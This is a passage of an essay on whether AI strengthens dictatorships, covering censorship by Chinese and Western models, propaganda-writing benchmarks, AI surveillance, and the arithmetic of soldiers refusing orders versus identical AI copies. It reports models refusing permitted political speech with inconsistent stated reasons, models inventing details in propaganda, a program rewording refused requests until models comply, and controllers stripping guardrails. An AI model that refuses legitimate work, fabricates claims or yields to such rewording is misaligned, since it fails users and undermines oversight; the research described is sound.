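The Chinese models refused 86.1 per cent of the requests set in China and 24.0 per cent of the same requests set abroad. Kimi, for example, supplied a plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the researchers changed only the names, to those of Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user towards official channels. General caution therefore cannot explain the difference.

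Requests to organise people raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 27.1 percentage points, while opposition to the government's policy raised it by 15.0. The models refused 53.7 per cent of requests to organise people even when the aim was to support the government. Requests to organise non-political events, such as a charity book drive, raised the rate by only 8 points. Someone supporting a strike would therefore probably have more trouble getting help with a rally than with an essay about wages.

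The study does not show that Chinese regulation caused these refusals, since Chinese and American models differ in many other ways. American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, though their baseline refusal rate was much lower. When Liu and colleagues instead compared refusals of harmful political and non-political requests, the difference between Chinese and American models was not statistically significant. The evidence for political censorship therefore comes from how each model treated China compared with other countries, not from how often Chinese models refused overall.

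### Cruder than a human censor

Human censors in China appear to be more selective than language models. In 2013 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors left much harsh criticism online and concentrated on posts that might bring people together to act. Tolerating complaints helps a government learn where officials are corrupt or policies are failing. The Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised a policy but involved nobody except the writer. The comparison is loose, since deleting a post differs from declining to help write one, but it suggests that models block speech that human censors might have let through.

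The models could make the distinction. When the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four Chinese models recognised individual criticism as harmless to public order, in the sense that it mobilised nobody, 95.2 per cent of the time. The fourth declined to classify some of the requests. A plausible reason the models did not apply the distinction is that a company risks punishment if it permits too much and risks little if it blocks too much. Human editors under the Editors' Law had a similar incentive, but they could judge each story as it came.

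Model censorship is also inconsistent. The gap between requests set in China and abroad was 62 points in English but about 20 in Chinese, partly because the models more often avoided requests in Chinese without openly refusing them. They did this in 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English. In a separate, preliminary test, a program reworded requests about authoritarian politics that Chinese models had refused in English. Within 64 attempts per request, it got the model to comply in 74.5 per cent of cases. This weakness is a reason for optimism, since a listener could not persuade a Soviet announcer to read a different script. However, most people will not try 64 versions of a question, so censorship can keep information from most of the public just by making it tedious to obtain.

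Repression may also make AI a worse censor. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Eddie Yang, who tested AI on Chinese censorship data. He found that the AI was less accurate where censorship and repression were already heavier, because frightened people hide their opinions and leave less useful training data. Accuracy fell further in crises, when people said what they thought. More data did not easily solve the problem, although data from freer countries helped. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but this does not remove the fear that leads people to hide their opinions.

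### Censorship that nobody ordered

Western models sometimes restrict criticism of foreign rulers even when the user lives in a free country. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026, its researchers sent requests from Australia for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about the five places that punish criticism of the authorities, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and 14 per cent of requests about the five that do not, including Chile, Japan and the United States.

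Individual models varied widely around the averages. Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59 per cent for the restrictive places and 16 per cent for the others. Claude Sonnet 4's explanations were also unreliable. It refused to make a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey in four out of five attempts, and once stated that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but it made flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles every time.

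The board could not determine why the models refused. Many refusals mentioned danger to protesters, which is a real concern in Thailand or Saudi Arabia, but the models were no more likely to withhold an opinion about restrictive governments than about permissive ones. There is no evidence that any foreign government ordered the refusals. This is a new problem for anyone relying on staff to resist censorship, because employees can disobey or leak an order only if there is one. An Australian printer asked to make a flyer about the Thai king would have had to decide for himself whether Thai law mattered in Sydney.

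### Models as propaganda writers

Rulers need writers as well as censors. For *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) collected claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media and from accounts linked to those states. They kept claims that would do serious harm if believed and that fact-checking had not confirmed as true. They then asked 17 models to write social media posts based on these claims, using four prompts that ranged from a plain request to one that cast the model as a news influencer or campaigner.

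Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote posts that kept the harmful claim or made it worse in 9.0 per cent of cases, compared with 44.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 90.7 per cent for Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral. In more than 60 per cent of their responses, the three Ministral models went further than the propagandists, adding invented details or sources that made the claim more harmful.

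The prompts did not mention propaganda or say where the claims came from, so high compliance does not show that a model would knowingly work for a foreign intelligence service. But a propagandist has no reason to tell the model his purpose, so the test resembles how he would probably use one. Low compliance may reflect a tendency to avoid politics altogether. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a usable post for only 70 per cent of harmless political facts, such as France's hosting of the 2024 Olympics.

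Quelle and colleagues also gave the models 50 factual statements critical of China, for example about the mass detention of Uyghurs. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote posts for 18 per cent of them, compared with 96 per cent of the harmless facts and 67 per cent of the state propaganda claims. The developer's filter for Kimi K3, another Chinese model, blocked 55 of the 200 requests critical of China before the model could answer. But GLM 5.2, also Chinese, wrote posts for 92 per cent of the critical facts.

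Differences between models in their willingness to work for a dictator offer less protection than such differences between journalists did. If nine in ten journalists refused, his newspapers could print only what the remaining tenth had time to write. He could still run as many copies of a willing model as he had computers for, even if nine in ten models refused.

### Cheap writers and loyal writers

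The economist Tyler Cowen gave a good reason to doubt that language models matter much to autocracies in *Maybe AI Isn't as Scary as We Thought* (July 2022): "Autocracies already could hire all the copy writers and editors they need." He expected text generators to help individuals and small businesses more, since they could never afford a staff of writers. In a later column, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Demand for Political Misinformation is a Bigger Problem than the Supply*, he added that political falsehoods spread because people want to believe them, not because they are easy to produce.

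He is probably right about cost, since a state that can afford an army can also afford a newsroom. CSET's *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists?* cites reports that influence operations are already extremely cheap, and suggests that some propagandists may lack a strong financial reason to use AI on a large scale.

He expected individuals to gain more, but whether they do depends on whose AI they can use. Cheap writing helps dissidents if a model will write for them. Kimi helped with a petition in Canada but did not help with the same petition in China. A government that blocks foreign chatbots can leave its citizens with only models like Kimi.

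The larger problem with the objection is that it treats a writer's wage as the whole cost of employing a writer. Each employee may also refuse, delay or leak, and hiring more of them increases that risk. If each of n employees has an independent probability p of leaking something serious in a given year, the probability that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that p, each employee's chance of leaking in a given year, is 0.5 per cent. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 10 per cent with 20 employees and 63 per cent with 200. These figures are illustrative and assume that employees act independently, whereas in a real newsroom colleagues inform on one another and one resignation may prompt others. Pay and fear reduce p, but not to zero. The Polish censor and the Russian editor both had secure jobs in systems that punished disloyalty severely. Replacing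 most of the staff with a model reduces n, the number of employees, which a bigger budget for writers cannot do.

Cowen could reply that leaks and protests by newsroom staff rarely changed what audiences heard, which is true of most broadcasts. Staff were a weak restraint, so replacing them with language models weakens the radio precedent only a little in ordinary times. The loss matters more in a crisis, when a few employees who air pictures the rulers want suppressed may affect who wins.

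Censorship by AI still requires some people. Pan and Xu cite reports that specialised teams from China's internet regulator audit how models answer sensitive questions, and companies need engineers to maintain the filters. Any of these people could leak the rules or quietly weaken them. But they work on general rules instead of individual stories, so fewer people have to learn what the government is hiding on a particular day. A Soviet censor had to read about a strike to suppress news of it, whereas an engineer who has already told a model to avoid the subject of strikes may never learn that one took place.

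## Watching the population: informers and mood reports compared with machine surveillance

Goebbels could work out how far a radio signal reached, but broadcasting did not show him what listeners thought. Dictatorships that relied on it therefore built separate organisations to find out, and rulers had to pay and supervise the staff and trust their reports.

### Mood reports and secret police

From 1939 to 1944 the Security Service (SD), the Nazi Party's intelligence agency, compiled secret reports on public opinion for senior leaders. Its informers listened to conversations in shops, on trains and in queues, and noted what people said about rationing, the war and the latest broadcasts. Historians value the reports because they were fairly frank by Nazi standards. As the war went badly, party leaders complained that the reports were defeatist, and the series ended.

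*The Dictator Dilemma* (2023), using a term from the economist Ronald Wintrobe, describes the general problem that people who fear a ruler flatter him, which can leave him with no way of getting the truth even if he wants it. A shrewd dictator looks for sources outside his inner circle, as the Nazi leadership did with the SD, but he still has to tolerate what they report.

The SD studied moods, while the Gestapo, the political police, pursued individuals. The Gestapo was smaller than its reputation suggests. *Gestapo*, published by Poland's Institute of National Remembrance (IPN), puts it at about 6,500 men in March 1937, or one for every 10,000 Germans. Przegietka's Polish article from the same institute, also titled *Gestapo*, gives 15,000 in September 1941 and more than 31,000 in January 1944, but by then the force was also policing occupied territory. New Histories (2011), a history magazine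 at the University of Sheffield, gives one agent per 2,000 people, which fits the wartime peak much better than the 1937 figure.

Such a small force depended on the public. *Social Penetration and Police Action* criticises the post-war image of an all-powerful secret police, which made the population look like mere victims. According to The Irish Times' *Careless whispers*, 75 per cent of the denunciation cases in Augsburg's court files for 1933 began with a report of anti-Nazi remarks overheard in a pub, but by 1939 the figure had fallen to 10 per cent. The arrests had taught people to keep quiet in pubs, so the Gestapo learned much less from what had been one of its best sources.

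East Germany's Stasi recruited informers on a far larger scale. The historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs counted about 189,000 of them in 1989, up from a previous estimate of 174,000, in a country of 16 million, according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008). Together with about 91,000 full-time staff, that is roughly one person working for the Stasi for every 57 East Germans. New Histories gives one in 63 as a conservative figure and one in 6.5 as the most extreme, compared with one KGB agent for every 5,830 people in the Soviet Union. Much of the dispute is about whom to count. The highest ratio includes people who passed on information only occasionally, while Müller-Enbergs left out informers who worked for the criminal police. Even by the lowest count, the Stasi had to recruit, meet and retain well over 100,000 informers, and read their reports.

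### One system that speaks and listens

When a striker's sister asks a chatbot how she can help at the factory, she gives its operator a written record of her interest, usually attached to an account. The model that answers her can also label the conversation by subject, by her attitude to the government and by whether she seems likely to act. A radio bulletin could have given her the official version of the strike, but nobody at the station would have known she was listening.

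GoLaxy, a company in Beijing, already combines watching people with influencing them. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes internal company documents that became public in 2025. GoLaxy collects social media posts, builds profiles of particular users, and then engages and manipulates those users through AI personas that adapt to each one. The company claims to have worked for Chinese intelligence and military institutions.

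AI can also read material that the state already holds. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) notes that sifting mass surveillance data once took millions of human analysts. Suppose that a million people each send 50 short messages a day, and that a human reader needs five seconds for each. Reading each day's messages would take about 8,700 people working eight-hour shifts, or one reader for every 115 inhabitants, not counting the staff needed to watch video. To read the same messages, a language model would need computers and a maintenance staff.

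According to NetAskari's *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (2025), Chinese police had long collected more data than they could process. The political scientist Margaret Roberts, interviewed by Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, says that surveillance before AI was limited because governments couldn't recruit, train and monitor enough people to do it. She adds that with machines, governments don't have to rely on watchers who have interests of their own. This is labour dependence again, and AI reduces it more in watching than in writing because watching took many more people.

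The mood report also has a successor in China's public opinion forecasting industry. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) describes how this industry, now about 18 years old, is automating its work with language models. Part of the evidence is files left on an unsecured server belonging to the technology company Baidu.

### What governments have deployed

Much of the evidence from China comes from tenders and official announcements, whose writers have reasons to exaggerate. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from an Australian think tank, describes the "City Brain" in Shanghai's Pudong district, which had at least 290,000 cameras by 2021. A 2023 tender for one town in the district asked for software that would monitor crowds in real time and trigger alarms, which the town could pass to the City Brain. In February 2025 the city of Hangzhou announced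 that it had added DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, to its own version. Police in Weiyuan County, in Gansu province, said that their DeepSeek system analysed suspects' movements and vehicles to help them deploy officers. Ryan and colleagues judge that generative AI is still at an early stage in these systems, whereas face recognition is mature. In 2020 the Hangzhou police system matched a man in the street to a known fugitive, but officers still had to go and arrest him, which they did within 17 minutes.

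Machine surveillance of private messages is further along. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026), an exiled Hong Kong activist, gives an example from September 2025, when microphones at a military parade picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A user of the messaging app WeChat sent a colleague a joke about immortality, which appeared on the sender's computer but never reached the colleague. Law explains that software scans messages first and human reviewers decide the ambiguous cases. Ryan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from more than 100 job advertisements for censors, though they expect the need for human reviewers to shrink.

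Some Chinese plans go well beyond anything known to be in use. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent from the Fujian Police Academy for detecting gatherings from cameras, sound sensors and official reports before they turn into protests. A university in Chongqing has designed a system for people who petition the authorities over grievances. It would class petitioners as high risk if, for example, they had gone a year without steady work or stayed indoors for a week. Several of these designs still rely on informers, with a machine reading the reports that "grid workers" send through an app. These workers are typically paid to watch their own neighbourhoods.

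Russia's best-documented system is Sfera, which lets passengers on the Moscow Metro pay with their faces. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) cites reports that by 2022 police had detained 141 people identified through Sfera for taking part in protests. Past protesters also reported being arrested shortly before major holidays, before any protest had begun. Here too, cameras identify people and police officers detain them. Democracies use similar tools. Thirteen British police forces operate vans with live face recognition, and officers have wide discretion over how to use them. American police who search Flock Safety's number-plate records must log a reason, but investigators found many entries too vague to audit.

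Benson and Goldstein report that Geedge Networks, which makes a commercial version of China's internet filter, has exported its systems to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. Geedge's researchers explored using language models to combine data on people's locations, contacts and browsing, and to predict what "harmful" individuals would do next. In 2024 a shortage of advanced chips pushed them towards simpler methods, and nobody outside the company knows how accurate its predictions are. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) investigates whether commercial models will help build such tools.

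### The arithmetic of false alarms

Finding a known fugitive is much easier than picking out future opponents from a whole population. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that prediction on that scale will always make errors. A predictive system gives each person a risk score, and someone has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. Lowering this threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people, who then have a grievance, while raising it spares innocent people but misses real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and do not expect better AI to remove it.

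The dilemma is severe because active opponents are rare. Suppose that a city of a million people has 100 real opponents, and that a system classifies 99 per cent of opponents and 99 per cent of everyone else correctly. It catches 99 of the 100 opponents. It also gets 1 per cent of the other 999,900 people wrong, so it flags 9,999 innocent people. The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

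Here p is the share of the population who are opponents, s is the share of opponents the system flags, and f is the share of innocent people it flags. With p = 0.0001, s = 0.99 and f = 0.01, the share of flagged people who are opponents is 0.0098, or about 1 in 100.

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, but it would change if the system became more than 99 per cent accurate. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, about half of its flags would be right. Their case therefore depends on their other arguments to show that it could not become that accurate. They expect people to change their slang, routes and habits as soon as they learn what the system looks for, so a model trained on last month's behaviour is always out of date. They also expect local officials to hide alerts when the leadership wants calm, and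 to invent them when it wants vigilance.

It is also unclear how much a ruler would mind 9,999 mistaken flags. At the Stasi's density in 1989, a city of a million would have had about 11,800 informers, more than one for every flag. At the Gestapo's density in 1937, it would have had about 100 officers, each with about 100 flags to investigate. The political scientist Jennifer Pan, in the same interview as Roberts, says that Chinese officials will accept many false positives to avoid missing anyone. Such officials can easily resolve the dilemma, at least until the public objects.

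Anastasopoulos and Lian's main evidence that the public will object comes from China's pandemic controls. A green, yellow or red health code on each person's phone determined whether they could travel. In 2022 officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from protesting over a banking scandal. That November, protests against lockdowns broke out across the country, and in December the government abruptly lifted most restrictions while continuing to detain some protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this cycle of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

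This is weak evidence about errors of prediction, because the red codes in Henan were a deliberate abuse and lockdowns confined people whether or not the codes were accurate. Pan attributes the backlash to the large share of the population whose daily lives suffered, and doubts that people would react the same way to errors that affected only a few. A single scan would wrongly flag 1 per cent of the population. But monthly scans of everyone, with independent errors each time, would flag about 11 per cent of innocent people at least once in a year, which would be harder for their neighbours to ignore.

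Iran's government installed cameras to identify women who broke the dress code, but many women continued to defy it. The cameras did not prevent the mass protests of January 2026, which the government put down by force. This is evidence that identifying people does not by itself make them obey.

### Checking the flags by machine

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that if a government verified every alarm, alarms would pile up and the system would lose its speed. This assumes that the reviewers are human. A language model could go through years of messages, travel and purchases for each of the 10,098 people flagged, for the cost of the computing.

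If the second check is also 99 per cent accurate, and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, about 98 opponents and 100 innocent people remain. Independent means that the second check is no more likely to misjudge someone the first check misjudged than anyone else. The table shows what happens if the two checks instead tend to flag some of the same innocent people.

| Checks | Opponents flagged | Innocent people flagged | Flags that are right |
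|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 9,999 | about 1 in 100 |
| Two, independent | 98 | 100 | about 1 in 2 |
| Two, with a tenth of the false alarms fooling both | 98 | 1,090 | about 1 in 12 |
| Two, with half of the false alarms fooling both | 98 | 5,050 | about 1 in 50 |

The reply to Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore depends as much on the review being independent as on its being cheap, and independence is hard to get. Suppose a teacher is on the list because she often visits a dissident, who is her cousin. A second model that sees the same visits will probably suspect her too, and a copy of the first model almost certainly will. A check that used different evidence, such as her messages, might clear her, but only if it found something that explained the visits, and cautious people leave little in writing.

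Security forces have also been careless about reviewing their systems' output. Sania and colleagues describe Lavender, which the Israeli military used to recommend targets in Gaza and which had a reported error rate of 10 per cent. The military stated that analysts verified each target against international law and its own rules. According to investigative reports, analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that it was male, so they would have missed any man whom Lavender had flagged by mistake. In Xinjiang, a police platform called IJOP selected Uyghurs for detention. Ryan and colleagues report that early versions wrongly classed some people as high risk and that police had orders to follow the platform without question. A machine reviewer would not skip steps to meet a quota, but its controller would still decide how strict it should be, and these cases suggest that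 many controllers would not care much about catching errors.

A ruler can avoid much of the problem by watching only people who have already drawn attention. Suppose 1,000 people have protested before and 50 of them intend to do so again. A single check with 99 per cent accuracy would catch about 50 and wrongly flag about 10, so more than 80 per cent of its flags would be right. The holiday arrests in Moscow fit this approach, and Anastasopoulos and Lian concede that AI works well on people the state already suspects. But this approach gives the ruler no warning of first-time protesters, who turn a small protest into a large one.

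### What frightened people reveal

Better checking cannot recover opinions that people never express. Eddie Yang's study of censorship showed that AI did worse where repression was heavier. Yang calls this problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in the abstract that Marginal Revolution reproduced. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes how Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a model that a real Chinese social media company used to detect political sensitivity. Adding data from Twitter, where people writing in Chinese used the words that Weibo users avoided, improved the model's accuracy.

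Farrell cites Yang's study to argue against Harari's suggestion that AI might make centralised dictatorships work. A ruler wants both to silence complaints and to know what people are complaining about, but the more complaints he silences, the less he can learn about them. Farrell mentions East Germany, which had more informers per head than almost any other state in history. Quiet anger still surfaced there in 1989, and the government fell.

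Today's language models ease part of this problem because they are trained on huge amounts of text from democracies, so they can recognise criticism without many local examples. But Law points out that Chinese internet users rely on puns and coded phrases that foreign text does not contain, and he advises Chinese people on Western sites to write plainly so that censors cannot learn the codes there. People who stay silent also give a model nothing to analyse.

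Cameras depend less on what people are willing to say. The economist Martin Beraja and his colleagues found that unrest in a Chinese region led local police and other agencies to buy more face recognition, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*. They argue that the technology helps suppress dissent. But a camera records who attended a protest, not how many people at home sympathised with it. People can also hide their faces, sometimes without meaning to. Pan recalls a visit to China when most of the women she saw outdoors wore sun masks that left only their eyes and mouths visible.

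Conversations with an AI assistant might reveal more of what people avoid saying in public. Someone who would never openly criticise the government may still ask an assistant why her wages are late, whether a rumour is true or how to get a visa. She has a reason to be honest, because a false question gets a useless answer. The assistant can ask what she means, which an SD informer in a queue could not do without arousing suspicion. It also has no career to protect, so it need not soften bad news as a local official would. However, models tend to tell users what they want to hear, so a ruler who asked one for a summary of the public mood might get a flattering account.

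All this would last only as long as people trusted the assistant. In Augsburg, pub talk became a minor source of cases only after six years of arrests, but news of an arrest over a chatbot conversation could spread much faster. A ruler could delay the loss of trust by using conversations only for mood reports and arresting nobody for what they said. He would then learn what people thought, but he would have to leave alone the opponents he found this way or arrest them on another pretext.

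## Enforcing orders: why rulers needed officials, police and soldiers

Rulers who relied on broadcasting also needed officials, police and soldiers, because a list of suspects, a camera or a radio transmitter cannot make arrests, collect taxes or run a ministry. If depending on them restrained rulers, obedient AI could remove a restraint that people assume when they treat radio as a precedent.

### Why rulers depend on the people they command

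The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, asked why a few people find it so easy to govern many. The governed could always overpower their governors, so he concluded that governors have only opinion to support them. He thought this held even for the harshest military governments. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

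Hume used "opinion" to mean the belief that a government is useful, or at least no worse than any likely replacement, and the belief that it has a right to rule. He did not mean affection. He treated fear as secondary because one man can overpower only a few people by his own strength. People fear a tyrant because they expect others to obey him. A ruler can therefore lose power very quickly once his guards begin to expect one another to disobey.

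Hannah Arendt's essay *Reflections on Violence* (1969) distinguishes power from violence. She defines power as people's ability to act together, which depends on numbers, whereas violence depends on weapons. She argues that a government always has better weapons than its citizens, but this advantage lasts only "so long as commands are obeyed". During the Hungarian revolution of 1956, she notes, weapons changed hands within hours.

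Arendt wrote that no government had ever rested on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. She thought only robot soldiers could change this, by allowing "one man with a pushbutton" to destroy anyone he pleased. The same essay repeats a forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". She published it in 1969, so similar forecasts deserve some suspicion.

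Gene Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent resistance, turned the same idea into a theory of how to bring rulers down. *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (Sharp, 1990) lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, people who cooperate, their skills, their habits and beliefs about obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish. All six depend on cooperation, even the ability to punish, because police and soldiers have to carry out the punishment. If enough people stop cooperating, and persist when the government punishes them, the ruler loses power. Refusal has to be widespread because a government can deal with isolated people one by one. Sharp therefore thought that resistance depended on groups that could act together, such as religious bodies, towns and voluntary organisations.

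Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, objects that dividing people into rulers and subjects leaves out too much. In a bureaucracy, nearly everyone both gives and takes orders. A regime can tie workers to itself with favours, or by involving them in corruption or repression. Martin also points out that people's ability to withdraw support depends partly on technology, which Sharp neglects. For example, a community that can feed and shelter itself can hold out longer. Sharp explains what mass refusal can achieve better than he explains when people will refuse.

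### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

East Germany's government controlled radio and television and had an exceptional number of Stasi informers, but it failed to stop a march through Leipzig on 9 October 1989. Hertle's *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* takes its title from a report on the mood among the Leipzig police, many of whom thought that police methods could no longer deal with the protests.

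The day before the march, the party leader, Erich Honecker, ordered regional party secretaries to prevent further "riots". The authorities in Leipzig assembled about 8,000 police, Stasi troops, soldiers and workers who served part-time in factory militias. They also sent about 5,000 party members and state employees to argue with the demonstrators. If a march formed anyway, the security forces planned to split it up, surround the separate groups and arrest the ringleaders. Revolution89's *9 October in Leipzig* says the local newspaper had helped to frighten people three days before the march by printing a commissioned letter in which a militia commander made clear that his men would use violence.

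More than 70,000 people marched, though the police had expected at most 50,000. Officials at the interior ministry in Berlin watched on a live television link without sound and saw no way to force the crowd off the ring road. Many of the militiamen had stayed at home or changed sides. Only one militia battalion appeared at full strength, and five smaller units had between 40.2 and 58.3 per cent of their members.

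Accounts differ on who called off the attack. According to Hertle, the Leipzig police chief obtained the interior minister's agreement at 6.35 p.m. that his forces should protect themselves instead of attacking. The acting local party secretary also ordered them to take no action unless the marchers attacked first. Hertle adds that the secretary consulted Egon Krenz, a senior party leader in Berlin, but that the march had already passed the railway station when Krenz called back. Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989* says that the secretary revoked the order on his own because nobody could reach Honecker by telephone. In both accounts, the decision was made by officials below the top leadership, who had to act quickly and could see events that Honecker could not.

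The militiamen's absence alone did not stop the attack. Hertle thinks the size of the crowd made the authorities unwilling to act, and 8,000 men might have backed down from 70,000 marchers even if every militiaman had come. Still, after some of their men failed to turn up, commanders had good reason to doubt that the rest would fight. The government also did not fully control the airwaves. Revolution89 notes that West German television quickly spread news of the march around East Germany.

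Refusal in Romania came later and had a greater effect. Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview with Harari, reports that the Romanian secret police had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 civilian informers at its height. In December 1989 the army fired on crowds for several days, then changed sides on 22 December. The dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, fled that day, and a firing squad shot him on 25 December.

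### Józefów and Iran

On 13 July 1942, the roughly 500 German policemen of Reserve Police Battalion 101 had an unusually good opportunity to refuse an order. They were to round up the 1,800 Jews of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland, send the young men to a labour camp and shoot everyone else. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) reconstructs the day from later interrogations of 210 former members of the battalion. The policemen's average age was 39, most came from working-class Hamburg, and they had grown up before the Nazis came to power. Their commander, Wilhelm Trapp, wept as he explained the order, and told the older men that they could step out if they did not feel up to it.

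About a dozen did so. Others asked to stop once the shooting had begun, or hid among the trucks, but the battalion had killed about 1,500 people by nightfall. In *Ordinary Men*, an excerpt from his book on the battalion, Browning (2024) estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of the men did not kill. The officers used the others, and in later operations they also left much of the worst violence to auxiliaries recruited from prisoner-of-war camps. Browning concludes that Trapp's offer "did not matter" to the outcome.

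Fear of punishment does not explain why so many men obeyed. Browning writes that no defendant in hundreds of post-war trials could document a case of someone being severely punished for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. A lieutenant who openly refused to take part went home to Hamburg and was promoted. Propaganda is not a sufficient explanation either. The battalion's officers taught Nazi ideology, but Browning doubts that the dull surviving course materials could have turned men into killers. He gives more weight to conformity, since stepping out meant looking weak and leaving the shooting to comrades. Career concerns also mattered, and two of the men who refused said that they had businesses to return to and did not need promotion.

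In Iran, refusal seems to have mattered little. Protests over the currency's collapse spread across the country at the end of December 2025. The government had a legal monopoly on domestic broadcasting, though many Iranians watched foreign satellite channels. On 8 and 9 January 2026 it cut off the internet while its forces fired on crowds in many cities. The government counted more than 3,000 dead, and human rights groups reported far more. No large unit is known to have changed sides, although the blackout would have hidden smaller refusals. Iran's rulers rely on the Revolutionary Guards, a force separate from the regular army with its own businesses and ideology, and on the Guards' volunteer militia. Both have much to lose if the government falls, which is what Hume meant by an opinion of interest.

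Arendt expected such cases. She thought that if Gandhi had faced Hitler or Stalin instead of the British, the result would have been "massacre and submission". On this evidence, a ruler's dependence on soldiers and police does little to protect a minority whom they despise or barely regard as people. It gives more protection to a large crowd of fellow citizens when the forces already doubt that the regime will last.

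The risk that soldiers will refuse may also restrain rulers while leaving little trace, because a ruler who expects refusal may never give the order. East Germany's leaders kept most of the army in the background in Leipzig, possibly for this reason. A history of refused orders therefore understates this restraint, though nobody can say by how much. It has sometimes worked, but it has been unreliable and has often failed the people who needed it most.

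### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose that an unlawful order needs 200 people, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently and a single refusal is enough to stop the order, the chance that it goes through is:

(1 − 0.01)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

If an order needs 200 people, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obey is about 13 per cent. If the ruler needs only five people, it rises to 95 per cent. Copies of one AI model that all decide alike in effect make a single decision, so the chance stays at 99 per cent even with a thousand copies.

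| Who has to carry out the order | Chance that it goes through |
|---|---|
| 200 people, each deciding independently | 13% |
| 200 people in 20 squads of ten, each squad deciding as one | 82% |
| 5 people, each deciding independently | 95% |
| Any number of identical AI copies that decide alike | 99% |

The second row is closer to how people behave than the first. Browning describes the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which a scientist told volunteers to give another person electric shocks. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor. In the standard version, two-thirds of the volunteers inflicted what they thought was extreme pain. In a version where the other members of the volunteer's group, also actors, refused to continue, 90 per cent of volunteers refused too. At Józefów, conformity encouraged obedience, because each man could see that almost everybody else had stayed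 in line.

The assumption that one refusal stops an order also overstates how well people check rulers. It may hold for the only officer who knows a launch code, but at Józefów dozens refused and the killing went ahead. If an order fails only when at least half of the 200 refuse, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, about 20 will refuse on average and the chance of reaching 100 is almost zero. But if all 200 follow the same cue, there is a 10 per cent chance that they refuse together and the order fails. Conformity therefore makes it less likely that anyone refuses, but more likely that enough people refuse to stop the order. In Leipzig, close to half of the men in several militia units were missing on the same evening, which would be very unlikely if each had decided independently of the others and of events in the city.

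Identical AI copies differ from an extremely conformist army in two ways that favour the ruler. First, he can test an order privately. A general who asks his officers whether they would arrest the parliament reveals his plan to people who may report him. A ruler who controls the AI can put the same order to one copy in private, and if it refuses, he can reword the order, retrain the model or try another model. The 1 per cent chance of refusal then delays him by an afternoon. Second, if the copies do not always decide alike, he can pass a refused task to another copy. If each copy independently refuses 1 per cent of the time, two attempts get the task done 99.99 per cent of the time.

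The other difference is that people respond to events. A militiaman could hear the chants, recognise a neighbour or learn that half his unit had stayed at home, and then refuse to continue. A model might also refuse an order during an operation if its guardrails required it, but a controller who wants obedience would remove the guardrails, or give each copy too little information to recognise what it was part of.

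The same arithmetic would help the public if the model reliably refused unlawful orders. If it refused 99 per cent of the time and all copies decided alike, an unlawful order would succeed 1 per cent of the time, a far better result than with the 200 independent people in the first row. The outcome depends on how models respond to such orders, which researchers have begun to measure, and on whether the controller can change the model.

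### An administration and army loyal to one person

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest argument that AI could end labour dependence. One part of it concerns singular loyalty, which means an AI workforce openly built to obey one person or a small group above law and institution. That part of the argument runs as follows:

1. Even dictators need soldiers to use force, officials to govern and workers to keep the economy running. Because any of these groups can withhold its work, power stays spread across society.
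2. AI that surpasses the best human experts, along with robots that can match people at physical work, could replace all three groups.
3. Armies will adopt such systems for fear of falling behind their rivals. Governments will adopt them to improve services and save money, and some leaders will want staff who obey.
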